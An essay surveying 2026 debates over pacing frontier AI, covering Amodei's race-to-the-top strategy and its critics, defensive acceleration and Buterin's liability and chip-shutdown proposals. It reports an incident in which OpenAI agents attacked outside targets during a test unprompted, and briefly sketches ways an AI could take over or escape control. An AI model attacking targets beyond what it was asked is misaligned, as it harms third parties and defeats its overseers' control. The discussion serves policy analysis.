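Publishing safety methods achieves little unless rivals want to use them. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company uses competition for staff, customers and good publicity to spread careful practices. His main example is recruitment. When someone turns down other offers because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the other companies why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but warns that rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what attracts talent, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

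Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two effects combine. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. Suppose its research and example cut that chance by a fraction *s*, while the extra speed, which leaves everyone less time for safety work, raises it by a fraction *a*. The chance of catastrophe with Anthropic is then *r*(1 − *s*)(1 + *a*). This is lower than *r* as long as *a* is less than *s*/(1 − *s*). So if Anthropic's good influence removes a fifth of the risk, its speed can add up to a quarter before the company does net harm. The figures in this table are invented:

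| Anthropic's position | Cut from safety work (*s*) | Rise from extra speed (*a*) | Risk compared with no Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close second | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Leader | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Leader in a tighter race | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.04 |

With these numbers, Anthropic lowers the risk by leading an ordinary race, but would lower it further by coming second. Amodei could therefore be right that taking part makes the world safer but wrong to try to lead. He says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind, so coming second is a real option.

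### How Amodei's demands grew during 2026

In January, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024. He thought they sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also regretted the backlash, which had left many politicians focused almost entirely on AI's opportunities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes him advising governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". He wanted companies to take voluntary measures and governments to pass laws for the problems that no company could solve alone.

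By June Amodei wanted the law to do a good deal more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. For that reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Anthropic instead backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Then the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could help people break into the computers of banks and power companies.

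Amodei now wants governments to regulate frontier models somewhat like airliners. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring the other three closer. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher measures. But he also wants drug regulators to move faster, as an accelerationist might, because he expects AI to produce more good medicines than they can handle.

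On 28 July, AI industry employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not yet for a slowdown. The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,200 a day after publication.

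In early September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter was in effect a reply to the employees, who wanted Washington to make coordination possible.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. One was recursive self-improvement, which he said had made AI progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, during a test, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

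1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls on China in the meantime.

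Amodei said he wanted companies to pace development, not pause it, and wanted outsiders to confirm that the companies had used the time to make each model safe.

Part 2, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using a new one internally. Without the rule on internal use, a laboratory that never sold a dangerous model could still use it for months to build its successor.

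Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he says, it would stop. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei would presumably answer that this is why he wants to slow down as well as stay ahead. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, doing both requires a lead large enough to give up some of it for caution.

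### What the company did in the meantime

Anthropic was at or near the frontier all year. In June, Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best available model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 19 November the company raised about $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest public share offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Part 2 appeared eleven days later. By then, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) noted, the shares had dipped below the offer price and recovered to almost $99. Investors in such a company are paying for growth, and a slowdown that bound only Anthropic would cost them money.

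Anthropic did slow down somewhat. Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Constantin, Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

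Six weeks is a real sacrifice if American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. Anthropic's new waiting period is much weaker. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to improve future models. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a laboratory trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would stop its researchers from using the newest one about 15 per cent of the time, and they could keep working with the previous model. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may get longer.

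Anthropic has also taken positions that have lost it allies. In July 2026 it did not sign an industry letter on open-weight models. Amodei's June essay proposes no separate rule for such models, but two of its general rules would restrict them. One would require developers of advanced AI to protect their models' parameters from theft, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them. The other would let the government reverse a release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Under these rules a developer could probably still publish small models, but not the most capable ones.

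A dispute with the Pentagon has hurt Anthropic more. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

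Amodei has no general objection to military AI. In the June essay he accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and proposes a mutual defence coalition that would deny advanced chips to its adversaries. He wants a ban on using autonomous weapons inside the United States, and wants the government to stop buying Americans' personal data in bulk. The dispute with the Pentagon shows that Anthropic will risk an important customer over a principle. But it does little to support the argument that careful companies gain influence by being at the frontier, since officials chose to label the company a risk rather than accept its terms.

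### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

The heads of rival laboratories now say similar things. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. When Amodei published his September essay, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours.

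Their agreement committed them to little, because the proposal would take effect only if everyone else accepted it. Axios describes the laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma. On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked for a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. DeepMind may sincerely want a common limit and still use the method until there is one. Anthropic does much the same, though with a two-week wait.

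Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists it among the laboratories with senior people behind the July statement. Because it has no products, it does not have to rush one out to match a competitor. It also gives rivals few practices to copy and outside researchers few models to study, so Amodei's argument about setting an example hardly applies to it. Its founders need a stronger version of the first step, which is that someone will build superintelligence and it should be them.

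### Objections from people who share the fear

Coxon, who resigned in September, thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, according to Stanciuc. In this account, he believed researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. His complaint was narrower than the headlines about his resignation suggested, and he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

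Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the stock. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as severely. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help it justify pressing on.

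Hubinger's public reply weakened Amodei's argument more than the resignation did. He said that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The second step of Amodei's argument is that careful choices can make the risks very small. If his own head of alignment science does not know which choices would do that, Amodei is hoping that future research will find them. Stanciuc sees a trap where others see hypocrisy, because everyone involved believes in the danger but nobody believes they can stop alone. That seems a fair description of the people, though it doesn't excuse a company that helped to set the trap by building a leading model.

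Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running a race to superintelligence in order to run a race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both. The trade-off might be worthwhile if the "top" were safe enough, but he thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei can reply that a follower has less influence on rivals and less evidence to show legislators, but he has not shown that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

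Some safety writers, including the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, object to this whole style of reasoning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders notes that people had plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project and for using its bombs on Japan, each time to prevent a greater horror. He would rather follow principles that limit the harm if such an argument turns out to be wrong. This is a good objection to anyone who says "better us than them", since almost every competitor in a dangerous race can say it. But principles also have to cover what to do when others keep racing, and abstaining then has its own drawbacks.

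Amodei also disagrees with pessimists about how dangerous the models are likely to be. He has criticised them for tacitly assuming that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal with complete dedication. A reader commenting under *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected that pessimists had argued carefully for this conclusion, not assumed it. An AI with complicated goals may still behave ruthlessly. If the pessimists are right, good training and supervision will not be enough, and Amodei's stated condition for stopping would already hold.

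### Objections from people who distrust the company

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, grants that Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. Karpf thinks companies will revise any voluntary promise that gets in their way, so they should not decide how fast AI is developed.

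Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

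There is some evidence that METR, the non-profit that assesses Anthropic, is independent. Within weeks of Anthropic agreeing to the assessment in October, METR published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei calls this process dangerous, so METR was not hiding the problem. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and had little reason to object to investors hearing how quickly its models were improving. A finding that prevented an Anthropic launch would be much stronger evidence of independence.

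Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The June essay proposes letting the government block a model, and Part 2 proposes requiring testing and embedded evaluators by law. Karpf's real objection is to Anthropic's influence over the content of the law, and he would prefer the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing rules more aggressively. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are suspicious of Amodei's second step for a related reason. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, and Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

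Accelerationists accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, wrote on X that the company was pursuing this strategy through fear-mongering. Trent calls pacing a moat. The state laws that Anthropic supports generally exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that start-ups say these exemptions do not free them from the burden.

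Amodei's positions on two legal questions count against this theory. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him saying elsewhere that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. An incumbent seeking protection would have asked for the opposite in both cases. In June, however, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted a "surgical" override of state law for the specific safety functions that a federal law covers.

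The suspicion about pacing itself is harder to dismiss, because if every company has to slow down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may say so because rivals would refuse any other deal, but a market leader would also like this one. So Anthropic's critics include people who want much more regulation and people who want much less, and the two groups nearly agree about the company's motives.

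### What evidence would settle it

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but the reduction in risk from its example and the increase from its speed would both leave evidence.

If the race to the top works, rivals should be quicker to adopt practices that Anthropic promotes than similar ones it ignores, and should keep the promoted ones when they become expensive. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is a convenient test because it has a date. A White House accord has since recommended similar steps, so anyone running the test would have to separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of the government's recommendation. It would also matter whether evaluators at other companies can publish unfavorable findings.

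Competitors' reactions to a strong Anthropic model would be evidence of whether its leadership accelerates AI development. The harm from that leadership is large if they bring launches forward, raise their spending or shorten their safety tests, and small if they keep to their schedules. If other laboratories use the six-week delay for safety work of their own, Anthropic's restraint is spreading. If they simply catch up, Amodei's hawkish critics will have a point about acting alone.

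Researchers would also need to compare how fast capabilities and alignment research are moving. METR found that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, but researchers still need a figure for how much AI speeds up alignment work. If it helps capabilities more than safety, the gap will keep growing even after the company has moved hundreds of people to safety work. The strongest evidence for the strategy would be if Hubinger could say in a year's time that Anthropic had a plan for superintelligence, and outside experts agreed with him.

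A laboratory's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that in November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chance to run OpenAI or merge the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach takes this as a sign that the safety talk is more than positioning. But Amodei might also have declined because he preferred to run his own company, so the refusals are weak evidence. Anthropic's conduct in January 2027 should be a better test, because Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security, and the company now has public shareholders who would notice an extension. If Anthropic published beforehand what results it needs to see, outsiders could tell whether it ended the delay because it had met them or because it no longer wanted to wait.

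## Defensive acceleration, which asks what to speed up

If Anthropic trains its next model six weeks late, everything the model could do is delayed by as much, including the medical research Amodei is impatient for. Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, would rather speed up protective technologies and hold back only dangerous ones.

The idea goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because someone, somewhere, will probably develop any technology that could make a lot of money, and with a weapon that copies itself, one violation might be enough to end humanity. Governments have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so Bostrom wanted them to speed up defences such as vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological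 weapons for as long as possible. He thought that advances that help attack and defence equally make no difference to security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains a lead over its enemies.

Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford and colleagues restated the principle in 2022 as differential technology development. They wanted governments to consider whole groups of technologies and change their relative timing, as governments already do when they speed up low-emission energy relative to dirtier kinds.

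Neither version requires decentralised power. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because it makes rules easier to enforce, and he accepted pre-emptive force as a last resort against a country that refused to regulate a weapon capable of destroying the biosphere. He also wanted superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers. So a person could accept the principle and favour either a world police force or a race to build superintelligence.

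### Twelve exposed months

Suppose an attack becomes possible in month 10 and the defence against it is ready in month 22, so people are exposed for 12 months. If each exposed month carries a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one over *n* months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Policy | Attack possible | Defence ready | Exposed months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
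| No change | Month 10 | Month 22 | 12 | 22% |
| Speed up the defence by 8 months | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 | 8% |
| Delay the attack by 8 months | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 | 8% |
| Speed up both by 8 months | Month 2 | Month 14 | 12 | 22% |

Speeding up the defence and delaying the attack are equally good by this measure, but they have different drawbacks. If the attack depends on a general tool, such as a model used to study proteins, delaying the attack also delays the tool's benefits. Speeding up the defence avoids this, but someone has to know in advance which defence people will need, and pay for it. A government that did both would have the defence ready four months before anyone could attack.

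General acceleration makes people safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. An accelerationist could object to the last row that faster progress might shorten every wait in proportion. If everything went twice as fast, the attack would arrive in month 5 and the defence in month 11, leaving only six exposed months. Bostrom made a similar argument for early superintelligence, which he thought would shorten the dangerous interval between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it. But attackers would work faster too, and if the monthly risk doubled to 4 per cent, the chance of catastrophe over those six months would be 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22 per cent, the same as before.

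### What Buterin added

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, popularized the idea and gave it its short name. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. A month after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, Buterin (2023) agreed with much of it in *My techno-optimism*. He thinks that technology has done far more good than harm, that delaying it by even a decade does enormous harm, and that American drug regulators are much too cautious. But he thinks AI differs from other technologies because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humans and might leave no survivors if it turned against them.

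Buterin also doubts that the search for profit will lead people to develop the right technologies. Accelerationists often observe that new technology solves the problems of old technology. He agrees, but says people have to make this happen. The ozone layer recovered because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund the research.

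Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence covers air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and vaccines. He wants people around the world to have a vaccine they can make locally within a month of a pandemic starting. The other two are cyber defence and info defence, which he separates by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a bank account is a thief, so the remedies for cyber attacks can be technical, such as safer operating systems and cryptography. For info defence, where people disagree about what counts as misinformation, he likes Community Notes, a feature of X that attaches a correction to a post when users from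 across the political spectrum approve the correction.

Buterin thinks all four kinds should work without a powerful central authority. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland could hand power down to its cantons partly because mountains protected it, whereas the open Eurasian steppe favoured conquerors. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then keep power permanently. AI makes this worse. Like Aschenbrenner, Buterin fears robot armies, which he thinks would let a handful of people rule a whole country when combined with surveillance software.

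Buterin dislikes the idea of a single international project to build superintelligence, which he thinks would tend to become a small world government. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for a decade or delay it by a decade for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust central authority more than most, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They led Buterin to wonder whether people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI, combined with compulsory open source for the models that remained legal. He raised this only as a question. The ban belongs at the doomer end of the line and the open models at the accelerationist end, so the line has no place for someone who is drawn to both.

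Buterin isn't confident in the opposite plan either, which is to have many competing AIs keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers try to stop any one program from dominating their network, and it took deliberate effort to bring the leading program's share down from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. An AI that improved itself could pull ahead much faster than anyone could respond. In the long term, he hopes people will merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a human involved at every step and moving on to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds, though he admits that the later stages get weird.

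### Defence with and without a central authority

Some people want to speed up defences and don't mind who controls them. Bostrom later described a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to inspect. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that this line of thought ties safety from dangerous technology to strict political control. Such surveillance might well stop a lone terrorist, but Buterin objects that the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and the disputed possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic.

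Funders also differ on whether projects must be open source. Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, runs a programme called def/acc. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advertised it alongside an interview with Buterin. Founders receive a stipend for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, and Entrepreneur First gets an option to invest $250,000. A founder could presumably build closed software for a spy agency and still count as defensive. Balvi, a fund for work on airborne disease that grew out of a large cryptocurrency windfall, requires its projects to be open source.

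One difference between the two approaches is what happens if the authority in charge becomes corrupt. An air filter still cleans the air, but a national system for detecting suspicious DNA purchases might be used to monitor the government's critics.

### Liability and an emergency brake

Air filters would do little to stop a company three years from building superintelligence. In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) calls this the most compelling criticism he had received and sets out what regulation he would support if time were that short.

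He is wary of detailed rules. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very good one for about $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and that governments would exempt them from any safety law.

Buterin prefers liability, which means letting people sue for the harm AI does. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI is used for, and a user who might have to pay for its actions will want an AI that keeps asking for instructions. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also make the companies that build and supply the models liable. His most original suggestion is to include the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a disaster, which would give laboratories and cloud companies a reason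 to secure their machines against any AI. Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a lawsuit can't take more from a company than it has, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. It could work like this:

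1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into every piece of industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer laptops.
2. Once a week, the hardware has to receive signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
3. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The signatures are the same for every device, so the three bodies can't let one data centre run without letting them all run.

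Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The scheme would also apply to armies, at least if they used the same hardware. He contrasts this equal treatment with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a race and then dictate terms to China.

Three offices that can switch off most of the world's AI still look much like central control, and since all three must sign to keep it running, any one of them could shut it down by refusing. Buterin can reply that they would have no power to choose favourites and no access to anyone's data. That makes abuse less attractive, but an official who could stop every data centre on Earth could still use that threat to bargain. Buterin calls both liability and the shutdown power temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today. He would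 use the time to build better defences.

### Buterin's quarrel with the safety-minded laboratories

During 2026 Buterin argued with people at both ends of the supposed line. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that in February he replied to the developer of an autonomous AI agent that putting more distance between humans and AIs was bad for the world. In May, Andreessen's venture capital firm published Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, an interview about what Buterin calls sanctuary technology, meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

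Buterin's dispute with the AI safety movement came in November. When Coxon left Anthropic and went public in September, he was following a strategy that people now call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against relying on it, partly because he wanted to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Buterin (2026) summarises that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that care about safety would race to build a lead, then pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous. They would use the lead to make one system as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

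Buterin finds Plan C high-minded in tone but the same in practice as openly nationalistic plans to dominate AI, since both call for the good side to go faster. He thinks it goes against the advice in one of Alexander's old essays, which was to fight with weapons that work better for whoever is right, such as logical debate, and avoid weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A lead in superintelligence would indeed be just as useful to a company that was wrong about its own virtue. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous, and they would end up in an arms race.

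This is a good argument against making Plan C the first choice, but Alexander doesn't do that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander about resignations but points out that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is for a world where that campaign has failed. Buterin's alternative, according to EconoTimes, combines public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Most of these would take years to build, so they can serve as a fallback only if people start on them well before anyone knows whether a pause will happen.

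### Giving defenders a head start

Many tools don't fit into either of d/acc's categories, defence and offence. Software that finds a flaw in a bank's computers is equally useful to the bank and to a thief, and a model that helps design a vaccine may help design a virus. Buterin accepts that some technologies fall on both sides, but he compares defence to freedom, an idea that people find useful even though they argue about whether heavy taxes increase or reduce it. His comparison is fair for air filters and missiles, which are easy to classify, but general-purpose AI is a common and important exception.

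Developers can still control who gets such a tool first. When laboratories withheld their strongest hacking models from the public in 2026, some gave selected defenders early access to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. In the worked example, this delays the attack and speeds up the defence.

The head start lasts only until someone releases or steals a comparable model. Once someone finds a flaw, whoever runs the affected system still has to install the repair. A large bank might do that within days, while a small water company with one technician might take a year, leaving it much more exposed on the day of general release. Early access therefore does most for the organisations that were already best at defending themselves, unless someone pays to help the others.

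It also lets a laboratory decide who counts as a defender. Buterin objects to a small group in one country deciding who will be a first-class or second-class citizen of the new world, and a hospital in Lagos might feel second-class if only American companies were on the list. A laboratory could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, admitting volunteers who maintain free software anywhere, and announcing in advance when the restriction will end. But somebody would still have to keep the model closed until then. When a tool helps both attackers and defenders, people who want d/acc to be defensive and decentralised may have to choose which matters more.

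In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the closed laboratories' lead as protection. He expects AI to gain abilities that nobody has thought to prepare for, some of them terrifying, and thinks the consequences could be worse if American companies with closed models were not well ahead. Buterin would presumably reply that those companies are themselves a danger that few people have prepared for.

### When the defence is late or never comes

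Some attacks may always take fewer resources than the defence against them. In the worked example the defence arrives eventually, but if it never did, speeding up research would be pointless and only restrictions on the attack would help. Nobody knows which real dangers are like this. Computer security looks fairly hopeful in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a piece of code has none of a certain kind. Biology looks harder, because a new pathogen can spread while doctors are still testing a vaccine. This is why Buterin strongly emphasises clean air, which helps against airborne germs nobody has identified yet.

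Buterin's plans rely heavily on cryptography, from private digital identities to the weekly signatures on AI chips. In October, Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin thought advances in AI could undermine it. By early December, American security agencies and a group of companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Better cryptography may well restore the defenders' advantage, but billions of devices use the old kind, and replacing it will be slow.

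It is also unclear who will build defences when attack technology or other products are more profitable. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the philosophy depends on people choosing to build only the right sort of technology, and on their peers admiring them for it. This culture would have to outlast its founders by generations, as religions have, whatever incentives people face by then. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, noted that Buterin had not said which changes to markets would steer investment towards defence. Buterin's later essay gives a partial answer, which is that liability would make customers willing to pay for security. He has also designed ways to fund public goods, in which jurors compare small numbers of projects and AI models extend their judgements to thousands more. These methods are still experimental, and the sums involved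 are tiny compared with what investors put into frontier models.

Superintelligence is a harder problem for d/acc than any of these. Buterin proposes a kind of defence against each of three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. But a superintelligence might find a fourth, and it would need only one that worked. The historical successes he relies on also involved problems that people had time to fix. They could breathe filthy air for a century before they cleaned it up.

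Better defences would still help against weaker systems, which are likely to come first, and against people who misuse them. They could also force a hostile AI to act more slowly or more visibly, giving humans time to switch it off. Buterin doesn't claim that these defences would be enough, so he also wants the emergency brake. His hope that people will merge with machines is a weaker answer to the objection. He thinks superintelligence could be five years away, and nobody expects brain-computer interfaces to let ordinary people keep up with one by then. By the reasoning in the worked example, he would need to delay superintelligence for a long time, and meanwhile his policy would look much like a doomer's.

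Publishing powerful models could help attackers too, but Buterin has some sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, he argues that open models reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. The worked example suggests he could be right about some models and wrong about others. Publishing a model brings both attacks and defences forward, and it makes people safer only if defenders put the model to use faster than attackers do. A company that maintains a popular browser can use an open model to find a flaw and protect a billion users with one update. If an open model helped an amateur make a virus, vaccine makers would have no similar shortcut, because they would still need trials, factories and willing patients.

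## AI ethics critics who reject the doom story and want strict regulation

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Buterin disagree about who should build superintelligence and when, but unlike most AI ethics critics, they all think someone might build it soon. The critics are scholars and campaigners who worry first about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they want the law to bind the responsible companies now. The best known include the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The AI Now Institute, a policy group in New York, turns similar concerns into proposals for legislators.

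### Parrots and wrongful arrests

Bender and Gebru wrote the critics' most famous paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google, and both lost their jobs in the dispute surrounding the paper. A language model predicts which words are likely to follow other words. The four compare it to a parrot because they think it assembles plausible sentences without any understanding of what they mean.

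Much of their argument concerns the size of the training data. Developers were collecting more internet text than anyone could read or document, and people who write online are not a fair sample of humanity. To build GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. A model trained on such text repeats its prejudices in fluent prose, which readers tend to trust because until recently it always had an author who meant something by it. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as a call to attack people. The translation read smoothly, so the police had no hint that it was wrong.

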